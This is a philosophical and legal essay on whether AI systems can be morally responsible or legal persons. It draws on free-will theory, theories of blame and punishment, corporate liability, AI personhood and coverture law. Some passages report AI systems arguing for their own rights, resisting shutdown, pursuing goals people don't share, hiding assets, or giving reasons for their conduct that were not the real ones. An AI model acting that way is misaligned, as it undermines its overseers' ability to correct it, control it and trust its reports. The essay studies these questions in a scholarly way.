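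In 2021 he still saw a big gap between pursuing goals and being a moral agent, and suggested two ways to close it. Engineers can program moral rules into a system, which makes its behaviour easier to verify. But writing the rules down is extremely difficult, because no list could cover every case in which a self-driving car has to choose between hitting a child and, say, swerving into the mirror of a parked car. Engineers can instead train a system on many examples of moral decisions, which may capture human judgment better but is harder to check in advance.

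*Beyond Personhood* finds it doubtful that artificial systems meet the control condition for many kinds of harm, because a system can represent complex moral judgments without controlling what it judges. For example, a program might classify a loan refusal as unfair even though the bank's rules require it to refuse the loan.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that free will requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. On his account, a mental state controls an action if the agent would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. For example, a committee member's intention to vote yes controls the raising of her arm. For a machine, one has to find out whether its goals and representations ever explain what it does better than the details of its algorithm do.

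Alternative possibilities are more contentious. When we explain why a self-driving car drove through a junction *rather than* stopping, we treat stopping as an option it had. But a deterministic program in a given state can do only one thing. The same worry arises for people if their brains are deterministic. List answers it with a notion of possibility that applies to agents but not to their underlying physical systems.

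Martela (2025) draws on List's conditions to claim that agents built on large language models have free will in what he calls a functional sense. List himself doesn't claim that any current system has free will. Even if Martela is right, responsibility requires more than free will. List describes free will as part of the agency of humans and other complex animals, but he doesn't think nonhuman animals can be responsible for anything.

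### Prediction and commitment

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, lack even the freedom that responsibility requires. A transformer computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, and a step called sampling then picks one. The paper holds that responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", which involves acting on one's own judgment of what is best. It argues that transformers lack this agency because they have no intrinsic intentionality (their internal states aren't *about* anything in their own right) and can't attribute actions to themselves.

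List would agree that randomness in sampling doesn't make a choice free, since he doesn't think free will requires unpredictability. But he would resist inferring that a system has no beliefs from the fact that it predicts words, just as a description of someone's neurons doesn't rule out the explanation that she voted for a party because she liked its policies. He cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that beliefs about the world might be very useful for predicting text, so training for prediction could produce them as a by-product. Gurnee and Tegmark provide some evidence of this, having found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and times.

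The point about commitment is harder to answer. When Tom promises to feed the cat, the promise still binds him on the third day, and he knows he made it. A chatbot that promises to do better may have no record of the promise in its next conversation. This is a serious lack, but engineers could perhaps repair it by giving the system a lasting memory and making its later conduct depend on what it has promised.

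### A Strawsonian test for strong AI

List's conditions include little about emotion. A Strawsonian will want to add it, and can do so while still holding that capacities largely settle who is responsible. The American philosopher Pamela Hieronymi reads Strawson as exempting those who lack the capacities that are statistically ordinary in the actual moral community. On this reading, the requirements would have been different if human emotions had been very different, but given the capacities people ordinarily have, whether a newcomer has them is a matter of fact.

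On this reading, a machine is responsible only if people are disposed to respond to it with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and the machine really has the ordinary capacities. These include the capacity to feel such attitudes itself, to see them as demands for a certain kind of regard, and to respond to them.

"Weak AI", in this debate, means a system that imitates human behaviour but has no inner life. It has no will that could be good or ill, so it is exempt for the same reason as a coffee table on which someone bangs a knee. "Strong AI" behaves the same way but has an inner life. If that inner life includes the right emotions, being made of code is no reason to exempt it. List instead uses "strong" for a system whose intelligence is about as flexible or general as a human being's, so a very capable chatbot could be strong in his sense but weak in this one.

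If weak AI became very common, its capacities might seem to become the ordinary ones. A defender of the view can answer that people wouldn't start resenting toddlers if the birth rate soared. That seems right, but it shows that what is "statistically ordinary" can't depend only on how many individuals have a capacity. One must already have decided whose capacities count, which is close to what the account was supposed to explain.

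Telling strong AI from a good imitation is also difficult. One cautious rule, from research on octopuses, is to credit the animal with a humanlike capacity only when nothing else explains its behaviour. A language model could hardly ever meet that standard. Unlike an octopus, it has learned from a vast amount of human writing about feelings, so imitation will nearly always be another possible explanation of its apologies.

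Because of the condition about people's dispositions, this account implies that a machine with all the capacities isn't responsible if its society is too prejudiced to feel anything towards it. This is the same problem as with the society that never resents women. A strict capacity-first philosopher would drop the condition.

### Whether responsibility requires consciousness

The strong-AI account requires an inner life because it requires felt emotions. Some philosophers think moral agency requires an inner life whichever account is correct. They mean *phenomenal* consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being, such as what it is like to feel pain. *Access* consciousness requires only that information be available for reasoning, memory and similar processes. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that functions exactly like a human being but feels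 nothing, would have only access consciousness.

In 2021 the philosopher Carissa Véliz called algorithms "moral zombies". She argued that a moral agent has to "feel the pull" of moral reasons, and that people act well partly because they imagine the pleasure or pain they might cause. To do this, they don't need to have felt every kind of pain. They need only some sense of what pleasure and pain are, which Véliz argued algorithms lack. Semler (2025) reports and disputes this argument in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*.

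Semler imagines engineers who can give a robot any capacity except consciousness, and asks what else it would lack. She argues that it could act on beliefs and desires, because many of these have no feeling attached. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, but the belief can still lead someone to pack a passport for Zurich. The robot could also have moral concepts. It would not know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop and that causing pain is bad, which is much of what anyone relies on when thinking about someone else's pain.

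An artificial agent without feelings could also respond to moral reasons. Suppose a man would injure a bystander if he took the quick route home, but no one if he took the slow one. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice the danger, count it against the quick route, and be able to choose differently if the facts are different. People often have feelings as they do these things, but Semler sees no step that depends on them.

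Véliz's case is strongest on moral understanding, the last capacity Semler considers. Semler observes that someone who has never been a refugee can still grasp why being one matters morally, and that people know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though they don't know what its suffering is like. These examples don't fully answer Véliz, since everyone in them has felt something. Semler recognizes this and replies that her opponents must explain how some minimal experience of pain could make moral understanding possible when extensive knowledge about pain could not. This is a good challenge, since it is hard to believe that stubbing a toe teaches anyone what is wrong with betrayal. Still, as she admits, no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her case that such a being is possible remains partly speculative.

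The disagreement may be more about caring than about knowledge. Semler thinks a nonconscious agent could want other people to be well off, and might even have more desires about others than about itself, since satisfying desires about itself would bring it no pleasure. Véliz's side will say that a state that merely steers behaviour towards other people's welfare isn't concern for them. Better evidence about what the robot knows wouldn't settle whether such a state counts as concern.

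Semler's final case is a zombie that has injured someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers compensation. She sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible. In Shoemaker's terms, it looks *answerable*, since its victim can ask for its reasons and get them. It is less clear that it is *accountable*, because people who resent a wrongdoer partly want the wrongdoer to feel the wrong. Semler accepts that her argument won't convince people whose theories of responsibility give emotions a central role, and she names Strawson and Shoemaker among them.

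### Ann, Beth and engineered values

When a philosopher says that robots can't be responsible because they lack some capacity, a roboticist can reply that future robots will have it. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), try to avoid this reply. They review the capacities usually proposed, including an ability to suffer that would make punishment possible, and grant robots all of them. Their imagined robot is conscious, has emotions, and can reflect on its values and adopt those best supported by reasons. They argue that it still might not be responsible, because of how it acquired all this.

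The argument relies on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works at philosophy for twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is equally talented, but years of careful reflection have convinced her that many other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what motivates Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase the ones that compete with them. Beth now works happily all day and, on reflection, approves of her life as fully as Ann does of hers. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous, or self-governing, and that Beth isn't. Since the two women are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, the difference must lie in their pasts.

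Mele explains the difference with the idea of an *unsheddable* attitude. A value or desire is practically unsheddable if a person's psychology keeps her from voluntarily bringing about conditions in which she could shed or greatly weaken it. Suppose a long holiday would weaken Beth's new values, but holding them ensures that she will never take one. She is then compelled to have them. On Mele's account, she doesn't hold them authentically unless she arranged the compulsion herself, as a smoker might by paying a hypnotist to make cigarettes permanently disgusting to him.

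Unlike Beth, a new robot has no earlier values for brainwashers to erase. But Mele thinks that values can be compelled without replacing earlier ones, as they would be if a devil created a person with unsheddable values already in place.

Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots. A robot needs some goal before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score, they take this goal to be the reward function that defines the score. The goal is compelled because other people supply it and the robot can't shed it, and it guides everything the robot later learns. The robot may surprise its makers, but it isn't fully responsible for actions rooted in a compelled goal.

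In 2016 they wrote cautiously that the capacities "may not be enough", but they also said outright that robots cannot be morally responsible because other agents design and program them. They repeat the stronger claim in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), arguing that robots, as products of engineering, cannot be autonomous in the sense that responsibility requires. They add that, if this is right, a robot can't be partly responsible as a member of a human-machine team either. Their position differs from a pure capacity-first view because it allows two agents with the same capacities to differ in responsibility. But it still holds that facts about the agent settle who is responsible, whatever the surrounding practice.

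### Genes, upbringing and the soldier's son

Hakli and Mäkelä expect the objection that the argument would show that nobody is responsible, since people don't choose their genes or their upbringing. They reply that whether outside influence undermines autonomy depends on the kind of influence. They describe a boy who takes on the values of his tyrannical father, a soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of bloodshed he begins to doubt what he is doing, and he is able to shed the values he was raised with and become a peace activist.

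List observes that no judge requires defendants to have controlled everything that formed their characters, because then nobody would ever be legally responsible. In his 2021 paper, List also compares designers with parents, who help shape their children but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. Both points weaken the crude argument that a programmed agent can't be free. But Hakli and Mäkelä can accept them and still argue that a robot is more like Beth than like the soldier's son.

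They create a worse problem for themselves by saying that the source of the compulsion need not be an agent. This clause extends the argument to a robot whose goals arose by accident, but it also makes human values seem compelled. Most parents could not stop caring about their children if they tried, and they didn't make themselves that way. Yet people still hold a father responsible if he lies to the police to protect his son.

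Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that the father's love doesn't fully determine what he does, since he can weigh it against honesty. But a robot's basic goal might not determine any more than that. They already grant that the robot can examine its values and adopt those best supported by reasons. If it can, the only thing it cannot give up may be the concern for good reasons that drives the examination, and that hardly seems to threaten anyone's responsibility. The argument is therefore more convincing against a machine with a narrow, fixed goal than against the fully equipped robot they set out to exclude.

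One can also deny that history matters and say that Beth is responsible for what she now does because she understands and endorses it, even though the dean wronged her terribly. On that view, a designed agent with the right capacities is responsible straight away. Someone who thinks history matters can treat the argument as a constraint on design, which engineers might satisfy by leaving a system's values open to revision.

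The history of women provides a test of the argument. Many girls grew up learning that a good wife defers to her husband. If this had given them unsheddable values, Hakli and Mäkelä would have to say that they were less responsible for what they did out of deference, and the error-correction reading would need an exception for them. But many of them came to reject the idea, which showed that their values, at least, were not unsheddable. Nobody could have learned this just by studying how they acquired the values.

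### Values that come from training

Hakli and Mäkelä had in mind robots with programmed goals. Current language models acquire whatever values they have through training. Developers train a network to predict text, then adjust it with examples and feedback until it mostly behaves as they want. A reward function may shape the model without becoming the model's goal, just as a child whose parents praise her for sharing may come to care about sharing and not about praise. The claim that a learning machine always serves a programmed goal therefore doesn't directly apply to these models.

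But Mele's account also covers attitudes that someone engineers into an agent after it comes into existence but before it has any relevant control over its mental life. This fairly describes a model in training, if the model has attitudes at all. Training is less exact than the dean's brainwashing, and its results often surprise the developers, so it looks more like an upbringing. Still, a value that a model acquires in training can be as hard to shed when the developers didn't intend it as when they did.

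So we need to find out whether a model can shed its values. Users can sometimes talk a model out of the values its developers tried to give it, but this is weak evidence of voluntary change, since Beth would not regain her autonomy if a second dean had her brainwashed again. In ordinary use, a model's trained parameters stay fixed, and unless its developers have added memory, nothing it concludes about its values in one conversation carries over to the next. The mercenary's doubts, by contrast, could build on one another for as long as he needed. A system that kept its conclusions and could revise its values in light of them would be more like him, but it would also be harder to control, which gives developers a reason not to build it.

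## The view that the boundary is a choice to be judged by its effects

Developers decide whether a machine can revise its own values. On the choice view, people also decide whether it counts as a responsible agent, and they should do so by considering the consequences. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2018 that AI systems and ethical frameworks are both artefacts, which societies made and can remake. Research therefore cannot discover the correct place for machines, because societies have yet to decide it.

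### Choosing the rule and the machine

Bryson defines a moral agent as something that a society deems responsible for its actions. The law on children illustrates this. Criminal responsibility begins at ten in England and at twelve in Scotland, and it would be odd to conclude that one of them has misjudged its children's maturity. Psychology can inform the rule, but legislators also have to consider which rule would have effects their society can accept.

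With machines, people choose what to build as well as where to draw the boundary. Engineers can design a machine to suit whatever status people are willing to give it, whereas nobody designs children to suit the age of criminal responsibility. Bryson advises against building a machine that suffers if its suffering would give it claims on us that we don't want to honour.

Her definition makes her sound like a conventionalist, and her view has some of the same problems. She allows that we can compare the morals of two societies, but only once we say what we are measuring. On her account, expanding the suffrage made societies more egalitarian, or their laws more coherent, but not simply "more ethical". A defender of the choice view can therefore condemn the exclusion of women for its effects, but someone has to decide whose welfare counts. A parliament of men that weighed only the effects on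 men might have found the exclusion acceptable. To rule this out, the view needs the premise that women's interests count whether or not anyone chooses to count them, so the premise cannot itself be a choice.

In *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue that tests alone will never determine whether an AI system is conscious, because people must interpret the results. That seems right, but the need for interpretation doesn't make consciousness a matter of choice. Radiologists have to interpret scans too, and their interpretation doesn't affect whether the patient has a tumour.

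Bryson herself would choose not to make machines responsible. She accepts that a machine can recognise which option a society prefers and act on it. A dog can do the same when it learns to stay off the sofa, but its owner is held responsible if it bites someone. She would likewise hold a machine's owner or operator responsible, or its manufacturer if it malfunctions. Her main worry is that making machines responsible would shift blame away from the people who made the decisions. A company could blame its software for the consequences of choosing to automate, and citizens might blame a robot instead of a politician for needless deaths in a war. Developers would also have a reason to keep their systems obscure, since a machine looks most like an independent agent when nobody can explain what it does.

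She takes seriously the opposing argument that treating a very complex system as an agent might turn out to be the simplest way to control it. In 2018 she answered that nobody had shown this to be necessary. Her reply depends on the evidence, so new evidence could change her verdict, as it could any verdict reached under the choice view.

### What blame is for

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, also judge the boundary by its effects, and they favour extending it. They consider systems that are agents in List's ordinary sense but may not be moral agents. They ask whether it makes sense to blame such a system, mostly setting aside whether it could be blameworthy. They think it could make sense even if no machine ever deserves blame.

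The argument has two premises. First, the practice of blame has several valuable functions, meaning good effects. Second, if blame would still have enough of those effects when people directed it at a new kind of entity, they have a *pro tanto* reason to extend the practice to that entity, which is a real reason that others can outweigh. For example, a friend's party is a pro tanto reason to go out tonight, even if an exam tomorrow is a better reason to stay in.

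Altehenger and Menges's main example is a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly ahead of the safety of pedestrians. One effect of blame might be to change how the car behaves, which requires some way for the car to register blame and learn from it. A human supervisor could review complaints and reprogram the car, or the car could learn from them directly. Altehenger and Menges point out that this could go more smoothly than it does with people, who often repeat what they know is wrong or respond to blame by blaming someone else. But a passenger could bring about the same improvement by pressing a "report a problem" button, without resenting the car.

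Blame also starts conversations. When someone blames a friend for a cruel joke, the friend can explain, argue or apologise. In 2024 Altehenger and Menges thought that no existing system, chatbots included, could do its part in such a conversation, because not even its designers could say why it had reached one decision and not another. A chatbot will readily give reasons for what it did, but they may not be the reasons it did it.

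They add, though, that people have valuable conversations about wrongdoers who can't take part. Americans learn from discussing slaveholders, and Germans from discussing Nazis. Pedestrians can discuss the car in the same way. They can also protest, which puts on record that nobody should treat them like this, whether or not the car understands.

Another function is signalling. Someone who reacts angrily to a racist joke shows the victim and bystanders which norms she cares about. If a robot waiter served white customers first, people might want to send the same signal. Altehenger and Menges expect this function to matter more as machines take over work that people do in public.

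The last function comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who understands blame as changing one's relationship with someone who has damaged it. An employer who finds that the butler has become careless with the staff plan may give the job to someone else. If an AI system drew up the plan and began to neglect it to hunt for bargains online, the employer could similarly stop relying on the system. People already do this with organisations, as in Scanlon's example of a ferry company that loses its licence after a fatal accident.

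So most of the functions survive, at least in part, but it is less clear that they are functions of blaming *the machine*. The slaveholders are dead, but they were people who could have known better, and those who protest against them are recording that fact. A badly designed road junction can favour fast traffic over pedestrians just as the car does. Residents often protest about such junctions, but they protest to the council. Those who object to the car's priorities may likewise have its manufacturer in mind.

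Altehenger and Menges note that a blaming response is informative partly because it is quick and hard to fake. This is a problem for justifying blame by its value as a signal, because if people started blaming cars for that reason, others would learn less from it.

Blame can also be useful without being fitting, just as it can be wise to laugh at a boss's joke that isn't funny. Altehenger and Menges accept this point. They hold that blame is *fully* appropriate only if its target is blameworthy, and they leave open whether machines can be. But they think blaming someone who isn't blameworthy is usually wrong because it hurts a person who doesn't deserve it. If blame can't hurt a machine, this objection doesn't apply to blaming one.

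Blaming the machine could still let the designer or the company escape blame. Altehenger and Menges agree, which is partly why they claim only a pro tanto reason to blame machines. Sometimes, they say, people should blame only the company. They add that in some cases no human is to blame, so blaming the machine lets nobody off, and that in others the culprit is far away while the victim is present and needs support at once. This last case is the most convincing, but it does more to justify an angry remark in the moment than a lasting practice.

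### Punishing what cannot suffer

Many people think that one function of blame is to give the guilty what they deserve. Altehenger and Menges do not think this function is worth having, because they see nothing good in itself about harming a guilty person. They also doubt that blame could harm a machine. To harm something, one must cause it pain, frustrate its desires, set back its interests or make its life worse. They think present systems probably feel nothing. A system may have desires, but there is little reason to assume that it wants to avoid blame, as nearly all people do. It is also unclear what a machine's interests or quality of life would be.

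The objection is older and comes from the debate about weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime. He considers the people who designed or programmed it and the officer who ordered its use. The more independently the weapon selects its targets, the less fair it is to punish either of them for what it does. That leaves the machine, but Sparrow holds that nothing can be punished unless it can suffer. An army could in theory build a robot that suffers, but the robot would then be a moral patient with as much claim to protection as the soldier it replaced, which would defeat the purpose of sending a machine. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

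The objection is strong against retribution but weaker against punishment that aims to prevent harm, because what matters then is whether the threat changes anyone's conduct. A system that pursued money or computing power might avoid acts that would lead to losing either, even if it felt nothing when it lost them. The law has also punished companies, which can't suffer, with fines for more than a century.

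### How companies became punishable

In the eighteenth century, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that a corporation could not commit a crime, although its members could. American law moved away from this view in stages. The decisive federal case was *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* in 1909. The railroad had secretly refunded part of its published charges for carrying sugar. A 1903 federal statute prohibited such refunds and treated what employees did in the course of their work as the company's own act. The railroad objected that a fine would in effect punish innocent shareholders without a hearing.

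The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Companies already had to pay damages for wrongs that their employees committed at work, and the Court saw no good reason not to impose criminal penalties too. By then corporations carried out most of the country's business, and the Court thought that exempting them all because of an old doctrine would take away the only effective means of stopping the abuse.

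The Court's reasoning is an example of the choice view. List would count some companies as moral agents in their own right, but the Court didn't need to. It attributed the employees' acts and intentions to the railroad because of the consequences of not doing so. The fine could still work even though the railroad could feel nothing, because shareholders dislike losing money and can replace managers who lose it.

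If the effects of making a railroad punishable were reason enough to do so, the same might be true of a machine. The European Parliament moved in this direction in February 2017 with a non-binding resolution. It asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, which might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

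Chesterman thinks the corporate precedent fails here. He separates instrumental reasons for legal personality from inherent ones, and lawyers have explained the corporation in both ways. Some see it as shorthand for a set of agreements among its members, and others as a fiction the state creates because it is useful. On the "realist" theory, a corporation has an identity and interests of its own, and a few realists even call it a moral person that deserves its status. Chesterman reports that theorists like this last idea better than judges do. The two kinds of reason can also mix. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person as a means of protecting something people valued for its own sake.

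The case for electronic persons depends on whether they would be useful. Chesterman objects that a corporation is made up of human beings, to whom its decisions can ultimately be traced, while an AI system is a product whose behaviour may puzzle even its makers. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. Commerce does not require electronic persons either, since software already makes binding contracts for its users under existing law, which treats the software's errors as the users' own.

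Chesterman's contrast is a little too neat, because companies can also be empty shells. In the 1980s a group of states used the International Tin Council to prop up the price of tin. The council ran up large debts, the price collapsed, and the creditors could recover nothing from the council and could not make the states pay through the English courts. Judges sometimes "pierce the veil" of a company and reach the people behind it, but they do so sparingly and mostly in cases of fraud or injustice. An AI person would share this defect and might also lack people inside it who mind the loss, which is what makes fining a company worthwhile. Chesterman allows that legislators could build corporate structures around AI systems, provided that any limit on liability is transparent and follows the ordinary rules for companies.

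### A person that cannot pay

One remedy, which List has suggested, is to back an AI system's liability with assets, guarantees or insurance, so that money is available to pay claims. How well this works depends on how much they cover.

Suppose a company owns ten delivery robots and has $1 million in assets. Each robot has a 2% chance each year of seriously injuring someone, and an injury costs the victim $1 million. A yearly inspection costs $8,000 per robot and cuts the risk to 1%. Inspecting a robot is worthwhile because it prevents an average of $10,000 of harm a year for $8,000.

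Now suppose that the law lets each robot be its own legal person, and the owner puts $100,000 into each. The total is still $1 million. (The table ignores the small chance of two injuries in the same year.)

| | One company | Ten robot persons |
|---|---|---|
| Money available to one victim | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Victim's unpaid loss | $0 | $900,000 |
| Owner's average yearly saving from inspecting a robot | $10,000 | $1,000 |
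| Cost of the inspection | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Does inspecting pay for the owner? | Yes | No |

The victim loses $900,000. The owner also now saves money by skipping the inspections, so an owner who compares the costs will skip them even without malice, and more people will get hurt.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank studies this kind of problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability. Ordinary firms can split themselves up too, but AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among a great many of them and put little money in each. Zucca argues that minimum capital requirements for each entity then stop working, and that grouping a few units together barely helps. In the example, putting the robots in pairs with $200,000 behind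 each pair would raise the owner's saving to only about $2,000 per inspection.

Compulsory insurance works well when accidents are independent of one another. An insurer that covers 1,000 inspected robots can expect about ten injuries a year, at $1 million each, and can pay for them by charging each owner $10,000 plus its own costs. Zucca's second concern is that many AI entities run on the same underlying model, so one defect could cause many accidents at once. If a defect had a 1 in 250 chance each year of making all 1,000 robots injure someone on the same day, the average cost would be only $4 million a year. But the bill when it happened would be $1 billion, and premiums set at the average would take 250 years to raise it.

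Insurance regulation may not address this. A common standard requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so it doesn't cover a 1-in-250 disaster. Zucca concludes that such a rule can provide almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

The model's developer is best placed to prevent the defect, but under present liability rules it bears only a small part of the harm. Zucca compares the arrangement to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Regulators make the lender keep at least 5% of the risk so that it has a reason to care whether the loans are sound. Zucca calculates that, for AI entities, the developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that the businesses using its model can't pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, it would have to bear all the harm that the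 model's defects cause.

Zucca thinks that limited liability for AI entities could be compatible with proper care if the law added together the liabilities of entities under common control, made developers liable for defects in their models, and required them to hold capital to pay. He therefore does not conclude that AI personhood is a mistake. But under these rules, the money for victims comes from the owner's whole business and from the developer, so it is hard to see what victims gain from the robot's being a person.

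### Machine companies and the "rights monster"

The effects discussed so far have been unpaid bills, but Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, are concerned with political power. They accept the old distinction between natural and juristic persons. They trace the idea of a juristic person to Pope Innocent IV, who in about 1250 described monasteries as fictional persons and insisted that they did not have the rights of human beings because they had no souls. Hoel and Aguirre argue that present AI systems don't qualify as natural persons, because even if they are conscious, their consciousness lacks the unity and endurance that personhood requires. They also argue that making these systems juristic persons would be disastrous.

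Some people expect a slippery slope, in which an AI system uses whatever rights it has to get more. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, explains that people find it much easier to see an AI system as human than to see a company that way, and that the system can argue for its own rights. The problem is worse because AI systems can be copied, so if they had the vote, they could soon outnumber human voters.

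The voting example shows less than it seems to, because legislatures can grant one right and withhold another. One person can set up many companies quickly, so no sensible country would give each company a vote in national elections. Hoel's more worrying case requires no new grant of rights. Companies in the United States have gradually acquired many of the rights of persons, including the right to spend money on influencing elections. If the law allowed an AI system to run a company by itself, the system could use all of these rights at once. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring such an entity, and Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, notes that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in June. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, had already argued, as a warning, that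 corporate rights are the closest analogy to robot rights.

Hoel and Aguirre want the law to keep every AI system under the control of natural persons, to register each system, and to require that courts can read the records of its decisions. They also recommend building networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying the systems personhood does not wrong them. Bryson gave much the same advice.

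Some defenders of limited rights for AI had anticipated parts of this. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use safety as an argument for such rights. They expect AI systems with human-level abilities to pursue goals that people don't share, which would put the two sides in dangerous competition. An AI system that can own property and make enforceable contracts has something to gain from dealing peacefully with people, and it also has something to lose, which the empty electronic person did not. They therefore regard basic private-law rights as a precondition for regulating such systems in other ways. The argument depends on the systems wanting what the law can give or take away, and on courts being able to find their assets, which a very capable system might be good at hiding.

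Hoel also argues that giving AI rights means losing control of it, because the purpose of rights is freedom from control. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, disagree. They argue that American law would allow a mandatory off-switch even for a future system recognised as a natural person with a right to go on existing, because courts already balance one person's rights against another's. The switch could only suspend the system, with its state saved, and someone would have to review the decision. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. This is a good answer to the claim that rights would forbid a shutdown, but it doesn't address the worry about money in politics, because a company can change an election long before anyone has a reason to use the off-switch.

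Su and Teo (2026), in *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, separate rights for AI from moral personhood. They argue, among other things, that such rights could serve as a counterweight to the power companies have over AI systems, and they reply to the objection that rights for machines would dilute human rights. If they are right, a legislature could give a system a few useful legal powers without implying that it is conscious or deserves anything. But people might not continue to see it that way. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, observes that law develops by analogy, and expects existing social and legal trends to lead eventually to some form of recognised personhood for AI. A judge who has spent years treating a system as the owner of a bank account may be more willing to extend its legal status than the legislature intended.

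## What changed when women gained rights

Ehrett expects the legal status of AI to grow by small steps, as the legal status of married women in England did. Parliament dealt separately with property, contract, civil wrongs, crime, jury service and the vote, and the last special rule about wives and crime lasted until 2014. Some of these reforms gave women a right and others took away a protection, though women had always been held responsible for most crimes.

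### One person in law

In the best-known account of coverture, the jurist William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries* in 1765 that husband and wife were one person in law. He said a woman's "very being or legal existence" was suspended while she was married, or at least became part of her husband's.

Many rules followed from this. A man could not make a contract with his wife, because that would treat her as a separate person. If someone injured her, she could sue only with her husband's agreement and in his name as well as her own. Anyone who sued her had to sue him too. He had to pay the debts she brought into the marriage and provide her with necessities such as food and clothing. Her money and movable goods became his.

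Actual practice was more flexible than Blackstone's summary. Rich families put property in trust for a daughter's separate use, and the courts of equity enforced these trusts. Church courts treated spouses as two people, so a wife could sue there alone. But early American legal writers copied whole passages of Blackstone on coverture, and his version passed from their books into state law.

Coverture applied only to wives. An unmarried woman or a widow, whom lawyers called a *feme sole*, could own property, make contracts and answer for her debts. Ruth could have signed a lease on the morning of her wedding but not that afternoon, though nobody thought marriage had impaired her mind. So the doctrine can't have rested mainly on a belief that women couldn't understand a lease.

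Blackstone gave other reasons, including the unity of the couple and the husband's power over his wife. When the law did consider her separately, it treated her "as inferior to him, and acting by his compulsion". For example, before she could transfer land by one formal procedure, someone had to question her in private to find out whether she was acting voluntarily. The questioning would have been pointless if the law had treated her as having no will of her own.

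### Property and contract

The first general reform was Parliament's 1870 *Act to amend the Law relating to the Property of Married Women*. It made a wife's wages and earnings her own, along with some savings and small inheritances. It also gave her new obligations. Creditors could now sue her instead of her husband for debts she had run up before the marriage. If she had property of her own, magistrates could make her pay for her husband's keep when he was poor enough to need parish support. She also became liable to maintain her children, as a widow already was, though her husband remained liable too.

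The rule about old debts was badly designed. Suppose Ruth married in 1871 with £300 in cash and £200 of debts. The cash would normally go to her husband, who was no longer liable for the debts. Ruth still owed them but might have nothing to pay with. Her creditors were much like Chesterman's injured pedestrian, who has to sue a car that owns nothing. Parliament amended the rule in 1874.

The *Married Women's Property Act 1882* went much further. A wife could now hold any kind of property without a trustee, make contracts, and sue or be sued without her husband. He was liable for her debts from before the marriage only up to the value of the property he had received through her. But unlike a single woman, she had to pay only from her separate property if she lost a case, and she could go bankrupt only if she ran a business separately from her husband.

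Most of these new duties arose because women now had money to meet them. People already believed that mothers ought to feed their children when Parliament, in 1870, gave some mothers the means to pay and then made them liable to do so.

### Who paid for a wife's wrongs

A tort is a civil wrong, such as a careless injury, for which the victim can claim damages. Under coverture, a husband was liable for his wife's torts. Blackstone explained that because the husband had to answer for her misbehaviour, the old law let him give her "moderate correction", as he might correct a servant or a child. By Blackstone's time, the right to hit her was in doubt, but courts would still let a husband restrict his wife's liberty for gross misbehaviour. Bryson wants the owners of machines to answer for them, partly so that owners keep their machines under control. Under coverture, the same arrangement gave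 a husband a reason to control another adult, his wife.

The 1882 Act allowed an injured person to sue a wife alone. It said her husband "need not be joined" in the case, which judges took to mean that he still could be. The House of Lords confirmed in 1925 that husbands remained liable. The *Law Reform (Married Women and Tortfeasors) Act 1935* ended a man's liability for his wife's torts merely because he was her husband. It also made a married woman liable for her own torts, contracts and debts as if she were single, and removed the special limits on her bankruptcy and on how creditors could collect from her.

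Suppose Ruth is married to a rich man, Daniel. She buys a piano from Tom on credit for £40, without Daniel's authority. Later she carelessly drives a cart into Tom and causes £100 of harm. In 1800 anything she had would have become Daniel's, but in 1900 and 1940 she has £60 of her own. The table treats Tom's two claims separately.

| | 1800 | 1900 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The piano (£40) | Nobody owes the price. Ruth's contract is void, and Daniel need not pay for a luxury he did not authorise. | Ruth owes it, out of her separate property. | Ruth owes it, as a single woman would. |
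| The injury (£100) | Tom has to sue them both, and Daniel pays. | Tom can collect £60 from Ruth, or sue Daniel as well and collect the full £100. | Only Ruth owes it. Tom can collect £60 and pursue her for the rest, if necessary by making her bankrupt. |

In 1800, Tom can reasonably resent Ruth for not paying for the piano, as with her promise about the cat, even though the law recognises no contract between them.

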